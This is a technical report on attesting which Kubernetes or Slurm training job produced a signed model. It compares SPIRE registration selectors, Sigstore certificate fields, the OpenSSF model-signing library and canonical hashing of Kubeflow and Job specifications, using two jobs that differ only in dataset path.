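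Some systems outside Kubernetes, including SPIRE's Docker plugin, can match environment variables. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor* describes a setting in that company's commercial implementation of SPIFFE that makes chosen environment variables available for attestation; none are available by default. If the training code took its dataset from an environment variable instead of an argument, an operator could use such a plugin to give Job A and Job B different identities. The plugin would check only the variables the operator had chosen, and the code could still ignore them. Most Kubernetes clusters no longer run their containers through Docker, so this approach is of little use on them. For Kubernetes pods, SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* lists properties much like SPIRE's, including the namespace, service account, owner's UID and image.

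### Three entries for Job A

An operator could register Job A at three levels of strictness. This command creates the loosest entry, with a parent ID shared by all the GPU nodes:

```
spire-server entry create \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer \
  -parentID spiffe://example.com/gpu-nodes \
  -selector k8s:ns:pretrain \
  -selector k8s:sa:trainer
```

To tie the entry to the image, the operator adds a third selector:

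```
  -selector k8s:container-image:registry.example/trainer@sha256:4c1f...
```

To tie it to the run as well, the operator adds the UID that Kubernetes gave to the stored Job:

```
  -selector k8s:pod-owner-uid:Job:9e27b4d1-...
```

| Entry | Admits Job A? | Admits Job B? | What else it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Yes | Yes | Any pod that runs as `trainer` in `pretrain` |
| Account and image | Yes | Yes | Any container with that image and account, whatever its command |
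| Account, image and run | Yes | No | Replacement pods for the same Job |

The image requirement fixes the files that the container starts with, but not what the container does with them or what other files the submitter makes available through a volume. A Kubernetes specification can override the command built into an image, and a training image normally contains Python and a shell, which can run any program the submitter supplies.

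The run requirement excludes Job B because Job B has a different UID. The entry also keeps working when a pod fails during a long run, because the Job controller's replacement pod has the same owner. With entries based on `pod-uid`, Job A would need at least 64 at the start and a new one for each replacement pod.

However, a pod's owner is an ordinary metadata field. The Job controller fills it in correctly for the pods it creates, but a user who can create pods directly could write Job A's UID there. An operator who relies on the owner's UID therefore has to stop users from creating pods directly in the namespace, or check the field during admission. Users can't choose a pod's own UID, because the API server assigns it.

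Kubernetes assigns the Job's UID when it stores the Job, so nobody can write the entry in advance. The first workers may request an identity before the entry reaches their agents, in which case the agents refuse and the workers have to retry. Before creating the entry, someone or something also has to read the stored Job and compare it with the approved specification. That comparison connects the identity to the dataset argument, and SPIRE does not perform it. If the comparison is wrong or never happens, SPIRE will enforce the entry just as strictly for a job that doesn't match the specification.

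The strict entry must also grant a different SPIFFE ID from the loose entry. If both grant `spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer`, Job B can still get that ID through the loose entry. An operator could give each run its own ID, perhaps with the specification's digest in the path, and a verifier would then accept only Job A's ID.

### What operators usually register

The documentation that operators are likely to copy uses the loosest of these entries. Anthropic's guide describes the namespace and service account as the typical selectors for a Kubernetes pod and uses both in its example command. The registration in Unit 42's walkthrough uses the same pair, as does Istio's documentation, which presents it as a simple example. Anthropic notes that SPIRE's Kubernetes controller, which registers pods automatically, builds the SPIFFE ID from the namespace and service account by default.

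This is a reasonable choice for the usual purpose of workload identity, which is to control access to other services. A database or API normally needs to identify the calling application and should treat all copies of it alike. Anthropic tells its customers to make their access rules as narrow as the workload allows, preferably by requiring one full SPIFFE ID. But if every job that runs as `trainer` has the same SPIFFE ID, even the narrowest rule cannot distinguish Job A from Job B.

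The process that SPIRE inspects can differ from the one that uses the credential. Anthropic's guide, for example, recommends `spiffe-helper`, a small program in a separate container in the pod that requests JWT-SVIDs from the agent and writes them to a volume shared with the main application. The agent then collects the container selectors for the helper. If an operator set up Job A this way and required the trainer image under `container-image`, the agent would refuse the helper's request. If the operator required the helper's image instead, the entry would admit a pod with any training image.

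The operator could require both images under `pod-image`, but any container in the pod with access to the agent's socket could then obtain the identity. The training program can avoid this problem by calling the agent directly, but the training code then needs a Workload API client, and code that may be malicious receives the identity directly.

### Entries that require a signed image

An entry that names an image digest has to change with every new version of the image. An operator can instead require that a trusted party has signed the image. Vega listed this as a use for SPIFFE in 2020, and SPIRE's agent can now check Sigstore signatures itself. According to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev, the operator lists the signer identities to trust, each made up of an OpenID Connect issuer and a subject. A successful check adds selectors that an entry can require. The operator can also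 list images that skip verification, so anyone relying on the check needs to know which images are on that list.

Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a similar check in a commercial SPIFFE implementation. A program on the node identifies the workload's image and fetches that image's signatures from the container registry. It sends them to Teleport's central server, which checks them against a policy before issuing an SVID. The policy can require more than a plain signature, such as a SLSA provenance statement signed by an automated GitHub workflow that ran from the main branch of a particular organisation's repository. The server still depends on the program on the node to report the right image.

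Such a check would prevent a user from putting arbitrary software in an image and running it as `trainer`. With a suitable policy, it would also let a verifier trace the image to reviewed source code. But the signature covers the image, which was built and signed before either job was submitted. Job A and Job B use the same image, so they have the same signatures and provenance statement, and both pass. Building the approved dataset path into the image as a default would not help, because Job B's specification could override it.

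### Clusters that use Slurm

Many research and AI clusters schedule their training jobs with Slurm, a system that queues batch jobs and assigns them to machines. SPIRE has a built-in workload attestor for Slurm. SPIFFE's reference describes it only as allowing selectors based on "Slurm job information", without naming them.

The usefulness of such a selector would depend on the information it used. A selector for the number Slurm gives each job would identify a run much as the UID of a Kubernetes Job does, and it would also need a reliable record of what the user submitted. A selector for the user or the account charged for the job would be no better than a Kubernetes namespace and service account. To distinguish jobs by their content, the plugin would need a selector for the submitted script and its arguments, or for a digest of them.

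### Dependence on the node and the server

The agent gets all its information about a process from the kernel and the kubelet on the same node. If somebody else controls the node, a stricter entry gives little protection, because the evidence for every selector passes through software they control. Vega's assessment, which draws largely on a 2018 security review, lists identity theft, such as one workload impersonating another, among the main attacks on SPIRE. An attacker could attempt this by breaking out of a container through a kernel flaw, which Vega presents as a hypothetical class of weakness, not a known vulnerability in SPIRE.

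Unit 42 showed in 2026 that someone with root access to a node can obtain the identities of the workloads on it. It recommends that operators restrict root access, prohibit privileged containers and treat a compromised node as a compromise of every identity authorised there.

The parent ID in an entry therefore affects security as well as convenience. Vega points out that operators can restrict a workload to a single agent, so that a compromised node elsewhere can't obtain its identity. A large training run can't use this protection fully, because its workers need the identity on many machines. If each of Job A's 64 workers runs on its own node and can obtain the same SPIFFE ID, an attacker who controls any one of those nodes can sign a model as the whole run. An operator could reduce this risk by granting the signing identity only to the worker that saves the final model, though the other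 63 could still affect the model's weights.

The link between the agent and the kubelet also needs protection. Vega warns that the agent, as configured at the time, did not verify the kubelet's identity when requesting pod metadata. Operators could turn on verification if their version of Kubernetes supported it.

SPIRE can also let other software request identities on a workload's behalf. Through the Delegated Identity API, an authorised program can send the agent a list of selectors, and the agent returns the SVIDs for all matching entries without inspecting any process. SPIFFE states that such a program can impersonate the workloads whose SVIDs it obtains. For example, it could obtain Job A's SVID by sending Job A's selectors, even if Job A had never run. In the newer, experimental Broker API, the agent collects the selectors itself.

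The SPIRE server is a more valuable target than any one node. Vega notes that an attacker who compromises its database can register their own workloads or add their own keys to the set that verifiers trust. If the server gets its signing certificate from an outside certificate authority, a compromise of that authority affects the entire trust domain. An administrator who can write registration entries has similar power without needing to compromise the server. They could create an entry that gives Job B the SPIFFE ID reserved for Job A, and Job B's SVID would then pass every check a verifier could make on it.

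## What Sigstore puts in a signing certificate

Kubernetes tokens and JWT-SVIDs usually expire within minutes or hours, so they are little help to someone who receives the model months later. Sigstore exchanges a token for a certificate, and anyone can check a signature made with that certificate years afterwards. However, Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, keeps only the issuer, namespace and service account from a Kubernetes token. The certificates for Job A and Job B therefore carry the same name and lack the pod UID that distinguished the two jobs' tokens.

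### One signature, step by step

Suppose one of Job A's workers has saved the final model, and a Fulcio server accepts tokens from the job's cluster. The signing program hashes the model's files and lists each path and digest in a manifest. It then creates a key pair in memory and reads the projected token, whose audience must be `sigstore`.

The program sends Fulcio the token, the public key and a proof that it holds the private key. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, the program can make this proof by signing the token's subject, which for Job A is `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer`. The proof stops a requester from obtaining a certificate for somebody else's public key, but it doesn't stop a thief with a copied token, because the thief can create a new key pair.

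Fulcio checks the token offline against the cluster's published keys. It then adds the program's public key to the certificate, writes the signer's name in the subject alternative name (SAN) field, and puts the token's issuer in a separate field. For some kinds of token, it fills in additional fields.

Fulcio records the certificate in a public, append-only log before returning it. It first sends the log a draft of the certificate, marked so that no client will accept it. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and Fulcio embeds that promise in the final version. This certificate log is separate from Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures.

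Job A's certificate would contain these details, along with the public key:

```
Subject alternative name:
  https://kubernetes.io/namespaces/pretrain/serviceaccounts/trainer
Token issuer:  https://cluster.example.com
Valid from:    28 October 2026, 00:20 UTC
Valid until:   28 October 2026, 00:30 UTC
```

Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes. During that time, the program signs the manifest and sends Rekor the signature, the certificate and a hash of the manifest. Rekor adds them to its log with a signed timestamp. The program can also get a timestamp from a timestamp authority, a separate service that signs a hash together with the current time. The program then discards the private key and saves a bundle, which is a file containing the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log.

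### Verification after the certificate has expired

A verifier needs the model, its bundle, and the name and issuer that they expect to find in the certificate. Their software obtains Sigstore's root keys through a secure update system and then checks that:

1. the certificate leads back to Fulcio's root certificate and includes the certificate log's promise;
2. its name and issuer are the expected ones;
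3. its public key verifies the signature on the manifest;
4. a signed timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes;
5. the model's files have the digests listed in the manifest.

The verifier doesn't have to contact the cluster, which may no longer exist. It also doesn't matter if the certificate has expired. Unlike a website's certificate, which has to be valid when a browser connects, a signing certificate only has to have been valid when the signer used it, and the timestamp shows whether it was. Someone who got the private key a day later could still make signatures with it, but couldn't get a timestamp from the day before. Sigstore therefore doesn't need a system for revoking certificates.

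The timestamp is only as trustworthy as the service that issued it. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a Rekor entry as a statement by one party that data existed before a certain time, and says that Rekor's operator could fake times over short periods. Larger changes are harder to hide because Rekor periodically signs a summary of the whole log. Sigstore's example configuration for organisations running their own servers includes a timestamp authority alongside version 2 of Rekor, a redesign that is cheaper to operate.

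The logs also help only if people read them. If an attacker takes over an identity provider, Fulcio will issue certificates in the names of that provider's users. Those certificates are useless unless they appear in the log, so the users can find them there, but Fulcio doesn't monitor the log on the users' behalf.

### What Fulcio keeps from each token

Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* specifies which claims each kind of token must contain and how Fulcio turns them into the name in the certificate. A Kubernetes token must include the pod's name and UID and the service account's UID, but Fulcio builds the name from only the namespace and the service account's name. Someone reading the certificate therefore can't tell the `trainer` account from a later one with the same name in the same namespace.

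For a SPIFFE token, Fulcio checks that the SPIFFE ID's trust domain matches the one in its configuration, then copies the whole ID into the certificate. Whoever runs SPIRE chooses the part of the ID after the trust domain.

Certificates are much more informative when the token comes from a continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests code automatically. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a workflow file in the code repository lists the steps to run. Fulcio uses that file's address, including the branch, as the certificate's name. It also copies other claims from the token into extension fields that Sigstore has defined for details such as the source commit and what triggered the build.

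| Detail | GitHub Actions | Kubernetes | SPIFFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the certificate | Workflow file and branch | Namespace and service account | Full SPIFFE ID |
| Version of the instructions | Commit hash of the workflow file | None | None |
| Version of the source code | Commit hash | None | None |
| Individual run | Web address of the run and attempt | None | None, unless the operator puts it in the path |
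| Type of machine | GitHub's or the customer's own | None | None |

A certificate for a GitHub workflow has two sets of fields identifying workflows, because one workflow can call another. The "build config" fields identify the workflow that started the run, and the "build signer" fields identify the one that did the signing. A company can therefore keep its signing steps in one shared workflow and trust that file, whichever project calls it.

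CI and cluster certificates differ because work is submitted to the two systems differently. A CI system reads its instructions from a file in a repository at a particular commit, so it already has the commit hash and can easily include it in the token. Sigstore also requires any CI system that joins to supply a claim identifying the instructions responsible for signing, and recommends one for their exact version. A Kubernetes user sends a specification straight to the API server, with no repository or commit involved. The API server then issues tokens for service accounts, which exist before the job and outlast it, so the token contains nothing about the job's instructions for Fulcio to copy into the certificate.

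Certificate contents also vary by CI system. Buildkite's certificates are named after an organisation and a pipeline. They include the source commit and the run's URL, but no digest of the build instructions.

Even GitHub's certificates don't record the values a user types in when starting a workflow by hand, because Sigstore has no extension field for them. If the dataset path were written in the workflow file, Job A and Job B would come from different commits, so a verifier could tell them apart. But if someone typed the path in when starting each run, the two certificates would differ only in details such as the run's address. The verifier would then need a reliable record of what the run received, just as they would with the UID of a Kubernetes Job.

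### The certificates for Job A and Job B

Jobs A and B get certificates with the same name and issuer when submitted as ordinary Kubernetes Jobs. The public keys and times differ, but they would also differ between two signatures by Job A.

Chainguard's *Zero-friction “keyless signing” with Kubernetes* shows the same thing in a working example on Amazon's Kubernetes service. A Job runs Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, with the image to sign among its arguments. The resulting certificate identifies the cluster, the `default` namespace and the `ecr-pusher` account. A certificate for any other Job under that account would have identified it the same way, whatever its arguments.

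The timestamp helps a little in identifying which job made the signature. If the cluster's records show that Job A was the only thing running as `trainer` at 00:20 on 28 October, the signature probably came from Job A. But the verifier has to trust those records, and anyone who could request a token for `trainer` could have signed from a laptop during the same minute.

With SPIRE, whether a verifier can distinguish Job A from Job B depends on the registration entry. If both jobs share the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer`, their certificates carry the same name. If the operator has given Job A's run its own ID, Fulcio copies that ID unchanged and the verifier can reject Job B. Fulcio only preserves the distinction the operator made when registering the job.

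Monitoring the logs wouldn't expose Job B either. A monitor looks for certificates that the owner of a name did not expect, and the lab expects `trainer` to sign models. When announcing model signing, Google (2025) said users can trust a signed model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and nobody has compromised it. Job B is consistent with that assumption, because the cluster ran exactly what a permitted user submitted and Sigstore signed the result correctly.

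### Choosing a name for a certificate

Fulcio discards the pod UID because of how people use certificate names. A verifier normally writes a policy once and applies it to every release. Sigstore advises anyone adding a new kind of identity to consider what a user would type as the expected name when checking a signature. The name should be as specific as possible without changing from one run to the next, and nobody should be able to create a resource whose name collides with someone else's.

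Under this advice, a certificate for a GitHub workflow would identify the signer by the address of the workflow file that does the signing. The repository's address would be too broad, because any workflow in the repository could match, possibly including one started by an outsider's proposed change. The job's ID would be too narrow because it changes with every run, so users would resort to a pattern that matches everything in the repository, which is about as broad as the repository's address.

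As with the job ID, nobody can write a pod UID into a policy before the run starts, and the problem is worse because a single run has many pod UIDs. A policy based on the service account stays the same from run to run, but it also admits Job B.

A digest of the job specification changes whenever the specification does, which would count against it under Sigstore's advice. But a verifier who has Job A's specification can calculate the digest in advance, which is impossible with a random UID. A policy that accepts exactly one digest is practical for a single large training run. It would be a nuisance for a team that launches hundreds of small jobs a day, since somebody would have to add each approved digest to the policy.

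GitHub's certificates use a stable name and put the identifiers that change, the commit hash and run address, in extension fields. A strict verifier can check these fields, and others can ignore them. The same arrangement would suit training jobs, with the account as the name and the specification's digest in an extension field, but only if the token contained the digest.

### Which clusters the public Fulcio accepts

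Anyone can use the public Fulcio server for free, but it accepts tokens only from issuers in its configuration. Sigstore's documentation lists Kubernetes clusters by host (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) rather than individually. When Chainguard published its demonstration, the public server had just begun to accept any cluster on Amazon's or Google's service, which Sigstore's code does with wildcard patterns such as `https://oidc.eks.*.amazonaws.com/id/*`. The list of accepted issuers can change, so an operator should check it before relying on it. Sigstore provides an API call that returns the list, and according to a comment in Sigstore's *fulcio_config_test.go*, the configuration file in Fulcio's code repository feeds directly into the public server.

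Because of the wildcards, any Amazon customer can start a cluster, create a namespace called `pretrain` and an account called `trainer`, and receive a certificate with the same name as Job A's. Only the issuer field would show that it came from a different cluster. A verifier who checks the name but accepts any Amazon issuer would therefore accept a model signed by that customer.

The public Fulcio would refuse Job A's token because the cluster's issuer, `https://cluster.example.com`, matches none of the patterns. A lab that trains on its own hardware would have to publish its cluster's public keys on the open web and persuade Sigstore's maintainers to add its issuer. The same applies to a lab's own SPIRE installation. An older copy of Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* named one SPIFFE provider, a container registry, but the more recent version names none.

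On Google Cloud, Cosign can instead detect the service account of the virtual machine it runs on and sign under that account's email address. This avoids the Kubernetes token, but the certificate still names only an account, without even a namespace.

### The OpenSSF model-signing library

Sigstore recommends signing models with a Python library and command-line program developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's format, which other tools can also produce. The signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes, so that weights, configuration and tokenizer stay together. The signer can use an ordinary private key or a company certificate instead of Sigstore.

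Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the effect on one of IBM's Granite models. The signed model passes verification, but fails after the user deletes its configuration file, even though the weights are intact. Since version 1.1.0, a verifier can choose to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. That option needs some care, because an attacker could then add a file to the model's directory without breaking the signature.

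The format has no place yet for a job specification, though Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section for custom fields as future work. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes integrity claims from provenance claims. In an integrity claim, an identity attests that a model has a particular digest. A provenance claim adds that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs. The library currently makes only integrity claims. Custom fields would allow provenance claims, but if the training code filled them in, Job B could enter Job A's details.

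Version 1.1.1, released in October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026. Its package page labels it alpha software, although the project called version 1.0 its first stable release. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a serious bug in the command-line program, which could report success even when verification had failed. An automated pipeline that relied on that result would have accepted altered models.

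Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists four platforms whose identities the library supports for automatic signing: GitHub Actions, GitLab's CI service, Google Cloud and Buildkite. The list doesn't include Kubernetes or SPIFFE, so Job A's code would have to read its token from the file and pass it to the library. Since version 0.3.1, the library has also ignored automatic identities unless users request them.

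#### Signing times

Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign or verify a model, and the reported figures vary widely. An early version of Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2024) reported 2.1 seconds to sign a 14-gigabyte model and 1.8 seconds to verify it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reported up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor. At four bytes per parameter, that model is about 6.4 gigabytes, so the rate is about 27 times slower than Sigstore's signing rate. Much of the gap probably comes from parallelism, since *Sentry* describes a hash that processes the model in sequence, while Sigstore's library can split large files into pieces and hash them separately. Gan and Ghodsi also built a version for graphics processors that hashed models up to 269 times faster.

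*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes, which agrees with the slower rate. A 140-gigabyte model would take about 20 seconds at the faster rate and about nine and a half minutes at the slower one, and neither matters much at the end of a 30-day run.

It is safer to hash the files before fetching the token, because the token can expire during hashing. By default, a JWT-SVID from SPIRE lasts five minutes, so if a script fetched one and then spent nine minutes hashing, Fulcio would reject the expired token. A one-hour Kubernetes token has about 12 minutes left when the kubelet replaces it, so a larger model that takes longer to hash could run into the same problem. The ten-minute lifetime of the certificate is rarely a constraint, because once the certificate is issued,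 the program only has to sign the short manifest.

Verification takes more time in total, since it happens every time somebody loads the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards adds as much as 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a system for running models on Kubernetes, where verifying a downloaded model is still manual.

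#### Who signs models in practice

The best-known deployments don't use a training job's identity. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs them just before publication, with its own private key. In a prototype that Google built for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, Kaggle signs each model on upload, under the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says this protects users from models posted under a false name.

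CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because a malicious insider could alter it before publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. A verifier with both signatures could confirm that the lab released the same files that the training account signed, but couldn't tell whether Job A or Job B had made those files.

### What a public log reveals about a lab

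Sigstore's public logs show who signed and when, but they contain no weights, and a digest doesn't reveal the file behind it. Job A's certificate would disclose the namespace, the service account and the cluster's issuer address. On Google's service, that address includes the project name, the cluster name and the data centre's location. A lab that names its namespaces after unreleased models would make those names public.

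The timing of the certificates could reveal more. Suppose Job A signs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, every six hours. Over 30 days it would leave about 120 certificates with the same name. A competitor could work out roughly when the run began, how long it lasted and when it was interrupted. Nobody can remove the entries, since the logs are append-only.

Sigstore's *Certificate Transparency Log Information* says that Fulcio writes every certificate it issues to its own log. The name and time therefore become public as soon as the job requests a certificate, even if the signature is kept out of Rekor. Cosign prints a warning for human users that their email address may end up in public logs, as reproduced in Chainguard's *How to Generate a Fulcio Certificate*.

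More informative names would make the problem worse. If a SPIFFE ID contained a digest of the job specification, the digest would be public too. Somebody who could guess most of the specification might then work out the rest by hashing likely versions and looking for a match.

### Running a private instance

A lab can avoid public disclosure by running its own Fulcio, logs and timestamp authority. The model-signing library has supported private servers since version 1.1.0, through a configuration file with their addresses and root keys. Companies already do this for other software. GitHub has an internal Fulcio, and Teleport's *Sigstore attestation* explains how to accept its certificates. GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* shows customers how to set up their own.

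Besides privacy, running a private Fulcio has other benefits. It can accept a cluster or a SPIRE trust domain that the public one would reject, and the cluster's public keys can stay on the internal network. The operator also decides which claims Fulcio copies into its certificates.

The lab then has to maintain a certificate authority, which includes patching flaws such as two reported in 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-22772 Detail* reports that in versions of Fulcio before 1.8.5, an attacker could get past the wildcard check on issuers and make the server send requests to internal services. OSV's *CVE-2026-49478* describes a worse flaw, fixed in 1.8.6, that let a malicious issuer obtain Fulcio's own Kubernetes token or substitute false keys for checking other tokens. Fulcio could then use the false keys to issue certificates for jobs that never ran.

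Signatures from a private instance are also weaker evidence for outsiders. CoSAI argues that signing makes attacks harder because, to stay hidden, an attacker has to compromise both the system that produces the model and the one that issues the certificates. If a lab's own administrators run both systems, they could issue a certificate in any name, leave it out of the log and backdate the signature. An outside timestamp authority would prevent the backdating and would learn nothing about the model except a hash. It would not prevent the lab from issuing Job B a certificate in Job A's name during the run.

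## What would have to be hashed to identify a submitted job

A digest of the job specification would let a verifier tell Job A from Job B, whichever credential carried the digest. But several documents could count as the specification. Kubernetes and its add-ons expand a user's twenty-line file into much longer objects before any container starts, and each version has a different hash. The issuer and the verifier have to agree on which object to hash and how to write it out as bytes. The best choice is usually the last object that still describes the whole run. For an ordinary Kubernetes job that is the stored Job, and for a job that goes through Kubeflow it is the JobSet.

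### From a TrainJob to its pods

Kubeflow is an open-source project for machine learning on Kubernetes. Its Trainer component adds a new kind of object, the TrainJob, which Kubeflow's *Democratizing AI Model Training on Kubernetes* presents as a way to spare researchers the details of the cluster. Platform administrators write templates called training runtimes, which hold settings such as the image and the failure policy. A researcher's TrainJob names a runtime and adds the code, the data and the number of nodes. As a TrainJob, Job A might look like this:

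```yaml
apiVersion: trainer.kubeflow.org/v1alpha1
kind: TrainJob
metadata:
  name: pretrain-run
  namespace: pretrain
spec:
  runtimeRef:
    name: trainer-runtime
  trainer:
    numNodes: 64
    args: ["--dataset=/data/approved"]  # Job B: /data/other
```

The image and the service account are missing because the administrator set both in `trainer-runtime`. A hash of this text would distinguish Job A from Job B, but it would stay the same if the administrator changed the image. Kubeflow's *Runtime Guide* gives an example that omits even more, a TrainJob whose specification contains only the reference to a runtime.

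Runtimes do change while keeping the same name. The guide shows the standard `torch-distributed` runtime with PyTorch 2.7.1. *Kubeflow Trainer*, a set of lab notes on an installation from January 2026, shows a runtime of the same name with PyTorch 2.9.1. Identical TrainJobs would have run different software on those two clusters.

The notes also follow a small TrainJob called `test` down to its pods. Trainer's controller created a JobSet, which is a Kubernetes object for managing a group of Jobs. The JobSet produced one Job, `test-node-0`, and the Job produced three pods. Each level adds something:

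| Object | What creates it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| TrainJob | The researcher, or Kubeflow's Python library | Runtime name, arguments, number of nodes |
| JobSet | Trainer's controller | Image, volumes and other settings from the runtime, and settings for distributed training |
| Job | The JobSet controller | A separate Job, with its own UID, for each group of workers |
| Pod | The Job controller | A worker number, a random name, a token volume and, after scheduling, a node |

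The settings for distributed training include environment variables. Kubeflow's *ML Policy* explains that, for PyTorch jobs, Trainer adds variables for the number of nodes, each node's rank and the address of the main worker.

Researchers often create a TrainJob from Python instead of writing it by hand. The source code of Kubeflow's Python library shows that it copies the text of the training function, along with its parameters, into the container's command. A digest of the TrainJob therefore changes if somebody edits the function or a parameter such as the learning rate, but it doesn't cover other files that the function imports.

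Other software can edit the TrainJob too. Kubeflow's *Runtime Patches* describes a list in which the user, admission webhooks and Kueue (a system that queues jobs until the cluster has room) each keep their own changes to the runtime's settings. A patch can set the service account, add a volume or choose the nodes, but it cannot change the training container's image, command or arguments. Trainer's webhook stamps each patch with the time of the last write, so the stored text differs between two submissions of the same patched TrainJob. Some patches can also change while the job is suspended, as it normally is while waiting in a queue.

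The runtime can change during a run. Rob Bell (2026) writes in *KEP-2599* that Trainer's controller fetches the runtime again every time it reconciles a TrainJob, which means comparing the objects in the cluster with those that should exist. Bell proposes that Trainer copy the runtime into a snapshot object at the first reconciliation and use that copy for the rest of the job. The original design called for runtimes that nobody could edit, but Bell writes that enforcing this caused friction for administrators. A report from the test-coverage service Coveralls (2026) shows that developers were testing code for the snapshots in June 2026. On a cluster with this feature, an operator could hash the TrainJob and its snapshot together. The timing would still need care, because the controller also reconciles suspended jobs and could take the snapshot before other software had finished editing the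 job.

Hashing the JobSet avoids most of these problems. The JobSet describes the whole run in one object and contains the complete pod templates, with the runtime's settings and the patches already merged. Its specification also stays the same when a run restarts with new pods after a failure. According to Kubernetes (2025), a JobSet can respond to a failed Job by recreating the entire set and resuming from the last checkpoint.

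The drawback is that nobody can calculate the JobSet's digest from the TrainJob without the exact runtime and the same version of Trainer. A simpler procedure is to submit the TrainJob in a suspended state, let the controller build the JobSet, and review that. The operator should calculate the digest when the job is released, in case a patch changed after the review. Pods go through admission control separately, so the operator also needs a rule that rejects any pod that differs from its template in ways the review did not allow for.

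### The user's file or the stored object

The same choice arises with a plain Job, though on a smaller scale. A reviewer can hash the user's file on any computer before submission, and the result doesn't depend on the cluster. But that hash doesn't reflect changes a webhook makes during admission. A hash of the stored Job includes those changes, but it also includes the harmless defaults Kubernetes adds, so it won't match the hash of the file.

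This problem occurs in Tekton, a system for running software builds on Kubernetes. Tekton's *Trusted Resources* documents an early-stage feature that lets the author of a build task sign its definition. Tekton checks the signature before running the task and stops the run if the check fails. This works for definitions that Tekton fetches from outside the cluster, such as from a Git repository. If somebody stores the signed task in the cluster first, Tekton's mutating webhook fills in the fields the author left out, and the signature no longer matches. *Trusted Resources* tells authors to write out every default value before they apply the task.

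That workaround is reasonable for a short build task. It is harder for a training job, whose author would have to know the defaults of Kubernetes, Kubeflow and every webhook in the cluster. Tekton's failure is safe, since it rejects a good task rather than accepting a bad one. But people tend to switch off a check that keeps rejecting good work, and Tekton has a setting that turns a failed check into a logged warning.

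Even a file with every default written out may not match what the API server stores. Job A's file asks for `nvidia.com/gpu: 1`, a number, and the API server stores the value as the string `"1"`. An upgrade can also add fields. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives the example of v1.29, which changed the pod format to support sidecars (helper containers). If a new version adds a default value to every pod template, every digest changes even though no user has changed anything.

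Mutating webhooks make the stored object even less predictable. They run in no fixed order, and Kubernetes may call one more than once for the same request. The guide warns against a webhook that adds a sidecar with the current time in its name, because a second call would add a second sidecar. Such a webhook would also give Job A a new digest at each submission.

The digest should therefore cover the object after all these changes. Validating webhooks are well placed to calculate it because they run last, as Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* confirms. To find the expected digest in advance, a reviewer can send Job A's file to the cluster as a dry run, which puts the request through admission and returns the finished object without storing it. The reviewer then approves and hashes that object, and has to do so again after an upgrade or a change to the webhooks. A hash of the user's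 file is also worth keeping, because that is the version people read and discuss.

### Calculating the digest for Job A and Job B

For a plain Job, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fetch the stored Job.
2. Remove `status` and the metadata that the server manages, such as the UID, resource version, generation and creation time.
3. Remove values inside the specification that belong to one run.
4. Write what remains as JSON in a canonical form, meaning a form with only one correct spelling.
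5. Apply the SHA-256 hash function to the resulting bytes.

Step 3 is easy to miss. Kubernetes gives each Job a selector, the rule that identifies its pods, and the selector contains the Job's UID. In the *Kubeflow Trainer* lab notes, it is `batch.kubernetes.io/controller-uid=6fa15312-…`. Kubernetes copies the same UID into the labels of the pod template. If these values stayed in, two submissions of Job A would have different digests. The `suspend` field should also be removed, because a queue switches it on and off.

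Step 4 is necessary because the same JSON object can be written with its fields in any order and any amount of white space between them. The published JSON Canonicalization Scheme sorts the field names, removes that white space and fixes how to write numbers and text. It leaves lists in their original order, which is right for a job specification because the order of a container's arguments can affect what the program does.

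For Job A, this command carries out all five steps:

```
kubectl get job pretrain-run -n pretrain -o json |
jq -jcS '{apiVersion, kind, namespace: .metadata.namespace, spec}
  | del(.spec.selector, .spec.suspend, .spec.template.metadata)' |
sha256sum
```

The `jq` program doesn't implement the full scheme, but its output is the same for a simple specification like this one. With line breaks added and some fields cut, the text that goes into the hash is:

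```
{"apiVersion":"batch/v1","kind":"Job","namespace":"pretrain",
"spec":{"backoffLimit":6,"completionMode":"Indexed",
"completions":64, ... "parallelism":64, ...
"template":{"spec":{"containers":[{
"args":["--dataset=/data/approved"],
"image":"registry.example/trainer@sha256:4c1f...", ...
```

Job B's text differs from Job A's only in `/data/other`. SHA-256 turns the two texts into 64-character digests that look nothing alike, so a verifier who expects Job A's digest will reject Job B's. If Job A fails and the user resubmits it, the new Job has a different UID but the same digest.

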